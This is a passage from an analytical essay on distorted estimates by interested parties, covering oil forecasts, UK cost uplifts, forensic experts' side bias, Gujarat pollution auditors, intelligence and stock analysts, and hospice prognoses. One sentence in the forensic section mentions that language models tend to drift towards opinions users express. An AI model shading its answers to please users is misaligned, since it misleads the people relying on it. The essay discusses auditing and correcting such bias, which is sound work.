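Nesvold and Bratvold tested the corrections on fields that had not been used to calculate them, by dividing the data into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. All three methods removed the average shortfall and produced ranges of about the right width. The companies' original forecasts scored worse than the curve from abandoned fields, and the corrected forecasts scored only slightly better than it. The companies' detailed reservoir models seem to have added very little to the forecasts of early production.

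A harder test corrected forecasts for newer fields using only fields that started before 2014, whereas the easier test had also used other recent fields. The ranges improved considerably, but output still fell well below the corrected means because the newer forecasts were even more optimistic than the older ones. Anyone with a record of past forecasts can use this method, including the owner of an AI agent, but the correction needs regular updating and will lag if the forecasts keep drifting.

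Even an accurate correction may not change which projects get approved. Eliasson and Fosgerau note that if a government has money for 100 projects and adds the same percentage to every cost, it will still choose the same 100. The total budget will be more realistic, which is useful, but the choice of projects will improve only if the uplifts differ between types of project with different records. Petutschnig (2019), in *An analysis of the petroleum industry's inability to deliver*, goes further by combining each company's forecast with the distribution of past results, much as the shrinkage formula does.

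### Compulsory uplifts in the UK

In 2003, the UK government made reference class forecasting compulsory for large public projects, including transport projects above £5 million. Park compared 39 transport projects approved after the change and completed before 2019 with 50 projects in the 2002 Treasury review. The later projects cost an average of 5% more than estimated, compared with 38% for those in the review. The government had aimed for a 50% chance of staying within budget, and 62% of the later projects did. Park also examined 68 US transport projects that didn't use the method. Their budgets were supposed to have a 70% chance of being enough, but only 53% were.

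Some of the fall from 38% to 5% is arithmetic. Suppose engineers estimate £100 million for a road that ends up costing £138 million. If the government adds a 32% uplift to the estimate, the overrun falls from 38% to about 5%, although the road costs the same and the engineers are no better at estimating. More realistic budgets are still useful, because a government can reject a road that isn't worth £132 million. But Park's comparison doesn't show that promoters became more honest or projects became cheaper.

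The comparison has other weaknesses. The earlier review covered many kinds of public project, while the later sample included only transport projects and left out cancelled ones, which may have been the worst. The overruns varied so much that an average over 39 projects is uncertain by about six percentage points. The difference between British and American overruns was statistically significant for all projects together but not for roads alone. Even so, the UK budgets seem to have been roughly right on average. The Department for Transport's *Rail infrastructure optimism bias covering note* also reports that, with uplifts and contingency funds included, rail estimates rose by only 7% on average as projects advanced.

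Flyvbjerg and Kahneman disagreed about whether the method works against deliberate exaggeration. Flyvbjerg thought it could do little where politics was the main cause of the errors. Kahneman told Park that it should reduce deliberate errors too, because it relies directly on past results, as long as an independent agency does the checking. Park thinks the UK figures support Kahneman. They fit that view, but an uplift would reduce measured overruns whatever their cause.

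Promoters can also adapt to a correction they expect. If they know the government will add 30% to their estimate, they can lower it in advance, and the correction will work only until enough new projects enter the record. But if the budget is generous, a contractor who knows there is spare money may have less reason to save it.

The uplift can be negotiated. For HS2, Britain's high-speed railway, the government started with the highest recommended uplift and reduced it as planners identified risks and made plans to deal with them. An article published by the London School of Economics argues that this restored the original optimism, because the uplift was meant to correct the promoters' confidence in their plans. The transport department's guidance, *TAG A1.2 cost estimation*, says that a project's own risk analysis doesn't remove the need for an uplift. That rule would be easier to enforce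 if the project's promoters didn't decide the uplift.

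## Experts and auditors paid by one side

Many professionals who make estimates have no stake in the decision but work for someone who does. A psychologist who testifies that an offender is dangerous gains nothing directly if the court confines the offender, but the lawyer who hired the psychologist may not do so again after an unhelpful opinion. This influence from whoever hires, pays or can dismiss the estimator is called client pressure. It's hard to measure from ordinary records because clients also look for experts who already agree with them. Two experiments avoided this problem by not letting clients choose their experts.

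### Scoring the same offenders for opposite sides

Some US states can confine sex offenders after their sentences end if a court judges them likely to offend again. The evidence often consists mainly of testimony from two psychologists, one hired by each side. For *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score offenders' files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

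Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes how the deception worked. The researchers offered free training in two common scoring instruments to experts who agreed to return a few weeks later for paid work. When they returned, each expert spent 15 minutes with a lawyer and then scored up to four files for $100 each. Everyone received the same files, which came from real past cases. The lawyer told the defence group that not every sex offender poses a high risk, and told the prosecution group that the offenders prosecutors brought to trial were more likely than others to reoffend. He also hinted at future work, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), a forensic psychologist's account of the experiment. Only four participants guessed that the job wasn't real.

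One instrument, the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), gives a score out of 40 and requires a lot of judgement, for instance about whether someone is "glib". The other, the Static-99R, mostly adds up points for facts such as age and past convictions. On the three main files, the prosecution's experts gave PCL-R scores about three points higher on average than the defence's experts. The offender in the fourth file had so few psychopathic traits that the scores had less room to differ.

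The largest effect in the experiment was a Cohen's *d* of 0.85, which means the average scores of the prosecution and defence experts differed by 0.85 times the standard deviation within the groups. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert will give a higher score than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the side made no difference.

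The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a trial would. In 29% of pairs, the prosecution's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Boccaccini told Pacific Standard that normal variation should produce such a gap in fewer than 3% of pairs. That benchmark seems too low because experts on the same side also disagreed a great deal. In one case, prosecution experts' scores ranged from about 12 to 35. A three-point shift between the sides and a 29% rate together imply a standard deviation of about four points within each side. Without any bias, that much variation would still produce six-point gaps in about 14% of pairs, so working for opposite sides roughly doubled the rate. Such gaps matter because a score of 30 is the usual mark of a dangerous offender.

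The effect was smaller on the Static-99R, the more structured instrument, but it didn't disappear. The difference in average scores was statistically significant for only one of the four files, but in 18% to 20% of pairs the prosecution's score was higher by more than two standard errors of measurement, the equivalent of the six-point gap on the PCL-R.

Experts can also choose how to present a fixed score. To turn a Static-99R score into an estimated chance of reoffending, an expert must compare it with a reference group, and there are several to choose from. Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues (2015), in *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases*, surveyed 109 evaluators and found that how they reported the score varied with the side they usually worked for. The survey can't show whether working for one side changed how evaluators reported scores or whether the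 way they already reported them got them the work.

### How many experts shifted

Murrie and colleagues concluded that some of the experts were swayed, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* adds that not every expert showed biased scoring. Neither source reports how many experts were swayed, and the study's design can't show this because each expert worked for only one side, so nobody knows what score the same person would have given for the other. A three-point gap could mean that every expert's scores shifted a little or that a minority's shifted a lot, though the researchers found that a handful of grossly biased experts could not account for it. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes to sex offenders didn't predict their scores.

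There was also no neutral group, so the gap could come from prosecution experts scoring too high, defence experts scoring too low, or both.

Murrie thinks the bias is unconscious. He told Childress (2013), in *Can Juries Rely on Forensic Experts?*, that the participants agreed their field had an allegiance problem, but hardly any of them believed it affected their own work. Older experts suspected younger ones, and state employees suspected those in private practice. Their denials are weak evidence of what they privately believed, since an expert who had deliberately shaded a score would probably deny it too. But they were paid the same whatever score they gave, and a 15-minute talk is little reason to lie. If the talk changed how they read the file, much as language models tend to drift towards opinions that users express, their private estimates moved along with their scores.

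### Lawyers' choices and experts' choices

*When experts disagreed, who was correct?* (Rufino, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2012) describes an earlier finding from real court cases that state experts reported much higher PCL-R scores than defence experts for the same offenders. But a lawyer can consult three psychologists and call only the one with the most helpful opinion. The scores would then differ by side even if all three were honest, for the same reason that approved oil fields fall short of their forecasts.

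The experts in the experiment were assigned to sides at random, so harsh and lenient scorers were about equally likely to end up on either side. The two groups also had similar attitudes to the confinement laws. Any difference in their average scores beyond what chance would produce must come from something that happened after assignment. This shows that adversarial allegiance, the tendency of experts to favour the side that hires them, occurs even when lawyers don't select the experts. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the gap in real courts comes from allegiance and how much from lawyers' selection of experts.

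Experts also choose which side to work for. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 US forensic psychologists whom they would work for in death penalty cases. About 68% would work for any of the prosecution, the defence and the court, and 20% would take no such cases. Another 9% would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and none would do the reverse. The 9% were more opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone.

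Murrie and colleagues argue that allegiance is probably stronger in real cases, where experts may work with a lawyer for months and can choose whom to interview. But real experts also expect the opposing lawyer to question them in public, which may restrain them. The experiment doesn't show which matters more.

### Later experiments and attempts at debiasing

Later results are mixed. In *Adversarial allegiance*, McAuliff and Arter (2016) gave 100 experts on witness suggestibility a simulated child abuse case. The experts showed some allegiance, but it didn't always affect how they assessed the evidence, and it seemed more likely when the evidence had no blatant flaws. That makes sense if experts show allegiance by resolving doubts in the client's favour.

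*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reviews two sets of European experiments that tried to create allegiance using letters from a prosecutor or defence lawyer. Sauerland and colleagues succeeded, but Arbiyah and colleagues failed with the same materials.

Otzipka and Volbert then ran their own experiment with 159 psychologists and psychology students. Participants read an ambiguous case file and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was that a child's allegation was based on real experience, which is close to stating a probability. The average rating was about 27 for those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer, 28 for those hired by the court and 20 for those hired by the defence. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06). Participants hired by the defence also chose more evidence against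 the allegation than those hired by the alleged victim's lawyer, a difference that was narrowly significant (*p* = 0.047).

The two results are about equally strong, so they don't show that allegiance affected the choice of evidence but not the ratings. Both are consistent with a modest effect, with a *d* of about 0.4 between the ratings for opposing sides. The experiment is also a weaker test than the American one because most participants were still students, they were paid in vouchers worth €5 or €7, and fewer took part than planned.

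Half of the participants had to use a structured method that compares rival explanations and favours the one with the least evidence against it. The method made no significant difference to their ratings or their choice of evidence. Sauerland and colleagues had already tried asking people to consider evidence on both sides and giving them alternative scenarios, but neither worked. Asking experts to reason more carefully has therefore not worked well so far, although this has been tested in only a small number of experiments, and the bias in them was often weak.

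### Telling people about the conflict

The usual safeguard is to disclose the conflict of interest and let the audience allow for it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah note in *The Limits of Transparency* that disclosure is part of nearly all conflict-of-interest policies. It takes little effort and doesn't change the expert's relationship with the client.

*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment in which people estimated the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a better view. When advisers earned more for high estimates, disclosing this made their advice more biased. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough.

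Disclosing an adviser's interest can make the listener's estimate worse. Suppose the jar holds $15. When the interest is secret, the adviser says $18, and the listener believes it and is $3 too high. After disclosure, the adviser says $22, and the listener takes off $3 and settles on $19, which is $4 too high. Disclosure helps only if the listener's discount grows by more than the adviser's exaggeration does.

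Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons for the extra exaggeration. Advisers may inflate their advice because they expect listeners to discount it, or they may feel that misleading a listener is acceptable once the listener has been warned, which is called moral licensing. The same three researchers tested both explanations in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

In other laboratory experiments, disclosure did less harm, or even helped, when advisers faced feedback, sanctions or professional norms. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that these experiments often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Cain co-wrote the original critique, so this is one side of a continuing dispute, but the objection is reasonable. A patient who learns that a surgeon earns a fee for each operation still doesn't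 know whether a particular recommendation is biased, and the surgeon may not know either.

Courts already have full disclosure of this kind. Judges and jurors know who hired each expert, but they don't know how much to adjust each expert's scores. They may also discount the two sides unequally, because other research by Murrie and Boccaccini suggests that jurors in these cases doubt defence experts more than the state's. A record of an expert's past scores for each side, compared with independent scores of the same offenders, would be much more useful than the client's name.

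### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly report from a licensed auditor, who visits three times and measures air and water pollution. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to change this arrangement for two years at about half of 473 factories, chosen at random.

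At the reformed factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges that never audited these factories made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges' readings. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

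Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the usual system. The auditors there didn't know this would happen. The table compares the auditors' readings with the repeat readings at both groups of factories.

| Share of readings | Usual system: auditor | Usual system: repeat | Reformed: auditor | Reformed: repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airborne particles at 75–100% of the legal limit | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |
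| All pollutants, within the legal limit | 85% | 56% | 67% | 62% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported almost three quarters of factories as just under the limit for airborne particles, while 59% were actually over it. The repeat measurements did not cluster just under the limit, as they would have if factories had cleaned up only as much as the law required, or if the regulator had set the limit at a level most of them already met.

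Auditors also gave readings just under the limit to some factories that were much cleaner. A full audit of a typical factory cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories under the usual system paid about 24,000 on average, so some auditors probably wrote down a passing number without taking measurements. Clean and dirty factories then received nearly the same reading. No later correction can distinguish them, just as no correction can distinguish between projects if a forecaster writes 85% on every one.

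The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. But auditors still reported far more particle readings just below the limit than the colleges found there.

The reform also reduced pollution. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the reformed factories than at the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. The improvement came from the dirtiest factories, so the share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. The regulator rarely threatened to close a factory that was slightly over the limit, but it usually threatened closure or cut off the electricity when readings were more than ten times the limit. The size of the average effect depends on a few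 extremely dirty factories in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11.

Under the old system, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could cancel the licence of anyone who filed false reports. But everyone involved knew that the factories paid the auditors, so the regulator largely ignored the reports. This protected it from false readings but made the audits almost worthless.

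### Which parts of the reform worked

The reform introduced random assignment, central payment, a higher fee and repeat measurements together, so the experiment measures their combined effect. Duflo and colleagues had too few factories to test each change separately, and they expected the parts to depend on each other. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would bring in work. A higher fee alone would give auditors no reason to measure anything, because they could keep the extra money and invent the readings as before.

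Some separate evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped. Reported pollution at the reformed factories drifted down during the first year, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began. It didn't jump at the other factories. But the researchers didn't randomise the bonus's timing, and more audit firms joined the reformed group that year, so something other than the bonus may have contributed. The bonus also can't explain the whole improvement, because auditors at the reformed factories reported higher pollution from the start of the reform.

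The evidence for repeat measurements is more tentative. Auditors whose readings had recently been checked became more accurate at factories under the usual system, perhaps because they realised checks could happen there too.

The experiment does show that the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest auditors. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked at both kinds of factory, and these firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at the reformed ones. The extra income also didn't simply make firms more honest, since that should have improved their reports at both kinds of factory.

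Duflo and colleagues estimate the cost at about $1,300 per factory and, very tentatively, the benefits at $7,300. They observed only two years, and warn that auditors and the colleges checking them might eventually collude.

### From measurements to forecasts

An auditor measures pollution that already exists, so a second team can measure the same chimney about ten days later, which makes distortion unusually easy to see. Nobody can check a single 80% forecast so directly. One substitute is to compare many forecasts with their outcomes, which can take years. Another is to have someone independent estimate a random sample of the same cases straight away, although this misses any error that both forecasters share. When the work itself can be tested, as with an AI agent's code, testing a random sample of it comes closer to the colleges' repeat measurements.

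Forecasters have much the same incentives. The auditors' reports decided whether a factory might face penalties, and their readings clustered on the safe side of the limit, as the threshold inequality predicts for an engineer who wants a project approved. Boutilier's scheme requires the board to know the engineer's stake in order to offset it. Random assignment and central payment reduce the stake whatever its size, so the board doesn't need to know it. They also weaken the obstacle in Cowgill's theorem, which arises because stakes differ between forecasters. An auditor who can't gain customers by pleasing a factory has much less reason to forgo even a modest bonus for accuracy.

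But a forecaster can come to believe a convenient number, whereas an auditor who invents a reading knows it's invented. The experts in the forensic experiment were randomly assigned and paid a fixed fee, yet they still leaned towards their client, who had briefed them on one side of the argument and might hire them again. A similar reform for forecasts would therefore have to change who briefs the forecaster and who can offer more work, as well as how the fee is set.

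Murrie has suggested using court-appointed experts, who would work for neither side. Otzipka and Volbert's experiment was a small, inconclusive test of this idea. The participants retained by the court did not differ significantly from either side in the evidence they chose, and their average rating was almost the same as that of the group working for the alleged victim.

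## Intelligence and stock analysts protecting their reputations

Unlike court experts, many economic forecasters and intelligence analysts have no client to please and gain nothing from any particular decision, but they still want people to think they are good at their job. That often makes them more accurate, but it can also make their forecasts too timid or too bold, depending on whose opinion matters to them and how those people judge them.

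### Trying to look well informed

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, analyse forecasters who care only about their reputation, not about what anyone does with their forecasts. Suppose everyone knows that economic growth averages 2%, and a forecaster has private evidence that, taken alone, points to 6%. If that evidence is as reliable as the known average, the honest forecast is 4%, halfway between the two.

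Readers later learn the actual growth rate and use it to judge the forecaster's ability. If they expect honesty, they can infer from a forecast of 4% that the forecaster's evidence pointed to 6%. The closer that evidence is to actual growth, the better informed the forecaster looks. But the forecaster expects growth of about 4%, so wants readers to think the evidence pointed to 4%. An honest forecaster whose evidence pointed to 4% would say 3%, so this forecaster also says 3%.

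Shading works only while readers take forecasts at face value. Once they expect it, they can work out the evidence behind the 3% as easily as they did behind the 4%, and the forecaster has a reason to shade again. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that no stable outcome exists in which forecasts reveal all the evidence. Vaguer reports can be stable, for example if forecasters report only whether the evidence is above or below average. If growth typically varies by two percentage points around its average, readers who hear "above" will expect about 3.1%, whether the evidence pointed to 3% or 8%. Such reports are unbiased, but they reduce squared error only about 64% as much as honest forecasts would.

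Contests have the opposite effect. When many forecasters compete for a single prize and growth turns out to be unusual, few of them will be near the right answer, so a correct extreme forecast has fewer rivals. A forecaster who reports a slightly more extreme number than their honest forecast loses little accuracy and has fewer competitors nearby. The table applies the paper's formulas to the same forecaster with the same evidence.

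| The forecaster's aim | Forecast |
|---|---|
| A small error, under a rule fixed in advance | 4.0% |
| To look well informed to readers who expect honesty | 3.0% |
| To look well informed to readers who expect shading | "Above average", which they read as 3.1% |
| To win a contest with many entrants | 4.5% |

The theory also assumes that forecasters don't know how good they are. Those who do know may exaggerate to show their skill, because well-informed people's honest forecasts are further from the average.

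The evidence for the model is mixed. *Looking into Crystal Balls*, a laboratory experiment by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, found that people reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, because when little is generally known about the outcome, forecasters have little to shade their reports towards. But participants also behaved in ways that the standard theory doesn't predict. Outside the laboratory, two studies cited by Ottaviani and Sørensen found that high forecasts tended to be too high and low ones too low, which the contest explains better than the desire to look well informed does.

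### Blame for missed threats and false alarms

Intelligence agencies answer to politicians who usually judge them by a few conspicuous failures. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how critics blamed US agencies for failing to "connect the dots" before the September 11, 2001 attacks, and then for connecting too many dots when the agencies concluded that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

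Tetlock and Mellers call this alternation "accountability ping-pong". After missing a threat, an agency requires less evidence before issuing a warning. It then raises more false alarms, becomes known for them, and starts requiring more evidence again. As with tornado warnings, the agency exchanges one kind of error for the other without getting better at telling real threats from false ones.

Hindsight makes the blame harder to avoid. If analysts give each of ten possible attacks a 10% chance, one should happen on average, but people who know that an attack happened tend to exaggerate how predictable it was. Agencies may respond by making vaguer forecasts, which are harder for critics to check.

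This account is plausible, but Tetlock and Mellers illustrate it with examples and hypothetical curves instead of measurements. They acknowledge that nobody knows how accurate the agencies are or how much they could improve.

### The accuracy of Canadian forecasts

One Canadian intelligence unit did record numerical probabilities. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) examines 1,514 forecasts made between 2005 and 2011 by 15 of its analysts covering the Middle East and Africa. Outside experts checked the outcomes. A typical forecast gave a 10% chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

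The forecasts were very good, falling on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their AUROC was 0.94, and their Brier score was 0.074. The calibration part of that score was only 0.016, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 13 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The average forecast was within one percentage point of the overall frequency of the events, so the analysts didn't lean towards saying yes or no.

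The remaining error was mostly underconfidence: the probabilities were too close to 50%, by an average of 7.6 points. Analysts were more underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. But they made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they weren't avoiding commitment by staying near the middle of the scale.

The results leave out about a fifth of the numerical forecasts because their outcomes were unclear. They also leave out statements that used words such as "could" or "might", which the unit considered too vague for a number. Treating those vague statements as 50% forecasts raises the Brier score to 0.097, which is still good. The analysts chose what to forecast, so their score isn't directly comparable with scores from studies where researchers set the questions.

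### Whether blame explains the underconfidence

Mandel and Barnes suggest analysts are cautious because they must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical officials. They contrast the analysts with the academics and other political experts in an earlier study by Tetlock, who were overconfident and knew their forecasts would be analysed anonymously. The analysts' greater caution on important questions is also consistent with this explanation, since a mistake on those would attract more blame.

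However, their data don't show that blame causes the caution. All 15 analysts worked under the same system, and nobody varied how much blame they faced or measured what they privately believed. Difficulty and importance together explained only about an eighth of the variation in underconfidence. The analysts' managers saw the numbers, but the politicians who might blame the analysts never did, because the numbers appeared only in internal drafts.

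There are simpler explanations. The researchers point out in Policy Options that it is hard to be overconfident when you are right most of the time. That explains the lack of overconfidence, but not why the analysts were more underconfident on the harder questions. The unit's scale may also have contributed, because it had no value between 90% and 100%. An analyst who thought an event was 96% likely but didn't want to claim certainty had to write 90%.

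*Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence* notes that intelligence analysts were underconfident in experimental tasks too. Nobody was likely to blame them for a wrong answer in those tasks, so caution may have become a habit that affects their private estimates. A better test would compare analysts' signed and anonymous forecasts on the same questions. Ottaviani and Sørensen propose a similar comparison for economists. Some surveys of economists have long been anonymous to encourage honesty.

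The Canadian results also don't test the cycle that Tetlock and Mellers describe. An agency reacting to a missed attack should raise its probabilities for all threats, as the asymmetric-loss formula would for rain, whereas underconfident analysts raise low probabilities and lower high ones. Swings in both directions could cancel out in the six-year average. The average also combines predictions that something would happen with predictions that it wouldn't, so it can't show whether analysts generally overstated or understated threats.

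### What helps a stock analyst's career

Stock analysts at brokerage firms forecast companies' earnings and recommend whether to buy the companies' shares. Professional investors value accuracy, and their votes in an annual magazine poll can greatly advance an analyst's career. But brokerage firms earn commissions when people trade, and many also have investment banking departments that companies pay to sell new shares. Both businesses benefit from optimistic research.

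Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, tested what employers rewarded in analysts, using the forecasts and job moves of about 12,000 analysts between 1983 and 2000. They counted a move to one of the ten most prestigious firms as a promotion and a move away from one as a demotion. The least accurate analysts were about 62% more likely than others to be demoted, and the most accurate were about 52% more likely to be promoted.

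Optimism also helped analysts' careers. Among equally accurate analysts, those who most often forecast above their peers' average were 38% less likely to move down and 90% more likely to move up. Only about 3% of experienced analysts outside the top firms were promoted each year, so the 90% increase is only about 2.5 percentage points.

Accuracy seemed to matter less, and optimism more, when analysts covered companies whose shares their own employer had helped to sell. The same was true during the stock boom of the late 1990s. These differences are statistically weaker than the main results, especially the difference in optimism during the boom.

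Firms can reward optimism without anyone misreporting, by hiring and promoting people who are sincerely optimistic. Hong and Kubik recall that Merrill Lynch lost Jonathan Cohen, an internet analyst who couldn't accept company managers' optimistic numbers, and hired Henry Blodget, who was happy to accept them. The study therefore shows what employers rewarded, but not whether analysts changed their forecasts in response.

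In *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. They were also more likely to lose them over bold forecasts, even after allowing for accuracy. Analysts without an established reputation therefore had good reason to stay close to the consensus.

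### Two messages about the same company

An analyst who is sincerely too optimistic about a company is likely to both recommend its shares too strongly and forecast its earnings too high. In *Do Security Analysts Speak In Two Tongues?*, Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2009) looked for analysts whose recommendations and forecasts were not equally optimistic. They used US data from 1994 to 2002 and focused on companies that had recently sold new shares.

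Affiliated analysts, whose employer had helped sell the shares, gave these companies an average recommendation of 4.02 out of 5, compared with 3.87 from other analysts. Yet their earnings forecasts were on average seven cents per share lower. They also waited 68 days longer than other analysts before downgrading a share, but updated their earnings forecasts about as quickly. If they had been slow to accept bad news, their forecast updates should have been late too.

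Malmendier and Shanthikumar then compared each analyst's recommendation with the same analyst's earnings forecast for the same company. The affiliated analysts whose recommendations were most positive relative to other analysts' tended to issue the most negative earnings forecasts. Unaffiliated analysts showed no such pattern.

Recommendations and earnings forecasts have different audiences. In an earlier study of trading records, Malmendier and Shanthikumar found that small investors bought after a "buy" recommendation and did nothing after a "hold". Large investors, who knew that analysts seldom say "sell", did nothing after a "buy" and sold after a "hold". Large investors also responded to whether an earnings forecast had gone up or down, while small investors tended to buy after any new forecast.

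A glowing recommendation therefore brings in trades from small investors and pleases the company's managers, though large investors discount it. A high earnings forecast doesn't attract small investors any more than a low one does. A high forecast just before the results also annoys managers, who want earnings to beat the forecasts.

This is good evidence that some analysts state views they don't hold, though not conclusive, because an analyst may sincerely expect a bad year from a company whose shares are cheap. But that explanation doesn't account for the similar results Malmendier and Shanthikumar report for forecasts of long-term growth. Their measures also suggest that between 44% and 76% of unaffiliated analysts distort strategically, so the exact share is uncertain.

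The low forecasts seem to conflict with Hong and Kubik's finding that employers rewarded high ones. Timing may explain part of this. Analysts' forecasts tend to start the year too high and end it too low, and Malmendier and Shanthikumar's comparison of individual analysts used only forecasts from the 80 days before the results. An analyst could therefore help sell shares with a high forecast early in the year and later help managers beat a low one.

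Researchers also disagree about how much harm the biased recommendations did. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?*, found from share prices and trading volumes that investors properly discounted for analysts' conflicts of interest, even during the boom, and concluded that these analysts didn't systematically mislead investors. That can be true of the market as a whole even if small investors lost money, as Malmendier and Shanthikumar found they did.

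### Numerical probabilities and scorekeeping

In Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, scoring would remove the incentive to shade forecasts if readers committed in advance to judging forecasters only by the size of their errors. The score must determine the forecaster's reputation, so the incentive remains if managers keep scores but still promote whoever seems most impressive. According to the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), working analysts are often more accountable for following procedures than for being accurate.

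Scoring the Canadian analysts' forecasts showed that they were underconfident. US and other agencies had long warned analysts about overconfidence, and more such warnings would probably have made the Canadian analysts' underconfidence worse. Mandel and Barnes calculated a simple correction that changes a stated 75% to 90%, for example, and a stated 25% to 10%. It reduced the typical calibration gap from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points.

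The correction was derived and tested on the same forecasts, so it would probably work less well on new ones. It also turns 90% into 100%, and an agency would be unwise to claim certainty on that basis. Policymakers who have already learned to read the unit's forecasts as too cautious would need to know about the change, or they would adjust forecasts that had already been corrected.

None of this measures whether scoring changes what analysts report. The Canadian analysts apparently received no systematic feedback on their accuracy during the study, and the study had no comparison group that did.

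### Forecasting tournaments

Tournaments provide better evidence on how to improve accuracy. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* describes one in which 743 people made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 world events over two years. Forecasters were more accurate if they were trained in probability, and also if they worked in teams that discussed their reasons. Teams did about 10% better than people working alone, according to Pharmacy Times' *Teams Better Than Individuals at Intelligence Analysis, Research Finds*.

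Researchers scored everyone in the tournament, so these comparisons measure the benefits of training and teamwork but not the effect of keeping score. Participants also didn't have to answer to a parliamentary committee if they failed to predict an attack. An agency could use a tournament to find good forecasters and methods, but it would still have to protect the forecasters from blame when their forecasts informed real decisions. It should also avoid giving a prize only to the winner, since that would encourage forecasters to exaggerate.

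### Separating research from investment banking

In 2003, ten large Wall Street firms settled with US regulators over biased research, and two more followed in 2004. They had to pay fines and separate their analysts from their investment bankers. This separation, like paying pollution auditors centrally in Gujarat, weakens the influence of people who benefit from a particular answer.

*Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations* (Kadan, Madureira and colleagues, 2009) found that optimistic recommendations became less common and more informative after the settlement and related rules. Many firms also replaced their five-level rating systems with three-level ones, which leaves analysts less room to distinguish between companies. The GAO, the US government's audit office, reviewed the research and concluded that studies generally associate the reforms with better recommendations.

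These studies can't easily isolate the effect of separation, because several new rules arrived at about the same time, soon after a stock market crash that had embarrassed many optimistic analysts. Separation also leaves other incentives in place. Brokerage firms still earn commissions from trading, and one study that Malmendier and Shanthikumar cite found that these commissions, more than investment banking, made analysts too optimistic.

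After the settlement, many analysts began to label their favourite shares "top picks". *Who Benefits from Analyst “Top Picks”?* reports that these were more likely to be shares in investment banking clients, but were also better investments than ordinary "buy" recommendations. Institutions, unlike small investors, could tell the good picks from the bad ones.

The settlement's special terms have now ended. The SEC, the US markets regulator, agreed to this in December 2025, partly because a general rule has covered the same conflicts since 2015 (*Global Research Analyst Settlement*, 2025). Cook, who heads FINRA, the industry body that wrote the rule, defends the decision in *Time to Move On*. Cook says that bankers still may not supervise analysts, influence their pay or review their draft research, and that the rule covers more than 250 firms outside the settlement.

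Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, objected to losing the settlement's requirement that a chaperone be present whenever analysts and bankers communicate. Cook replies that in 2014 analysts at several firms under the settlement broke the rules to compete for a share sale, just as an analyst at another firm did. The 2014 case shows that the settlement didn't prevent every violation, but not how many it prevented. A better test would compare the former settlement firms' recommendations before and after the change, using firms that never had chaperones as a control.

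## Doctors' survival estimates that open access to care

Two studies asked doctors in Chicago directly for their private estimates of how long patients would live, whereas researchers had to infer the private beliefs of banks and stock analysts from interest rates and mismatched messages. The patients had just entered hospice, which is care for dying people that aims at comfort instead of cure.

### Estimates that patients never heard

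For *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) telephoned the doctors who had referred patients to five hospice programmes in 1996. 343 doctors estimated how long 468 patients would live. The doctors had little reason to distort their answers, because the hospices had already admitted the patients and the researchers did not tell patients the estimates.

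Half of the patients died within 24 days. The study counted an estimate as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. By that standard, 20% of estimates were accurate, 63% were too optimistic, and 17% were too pessimistic.

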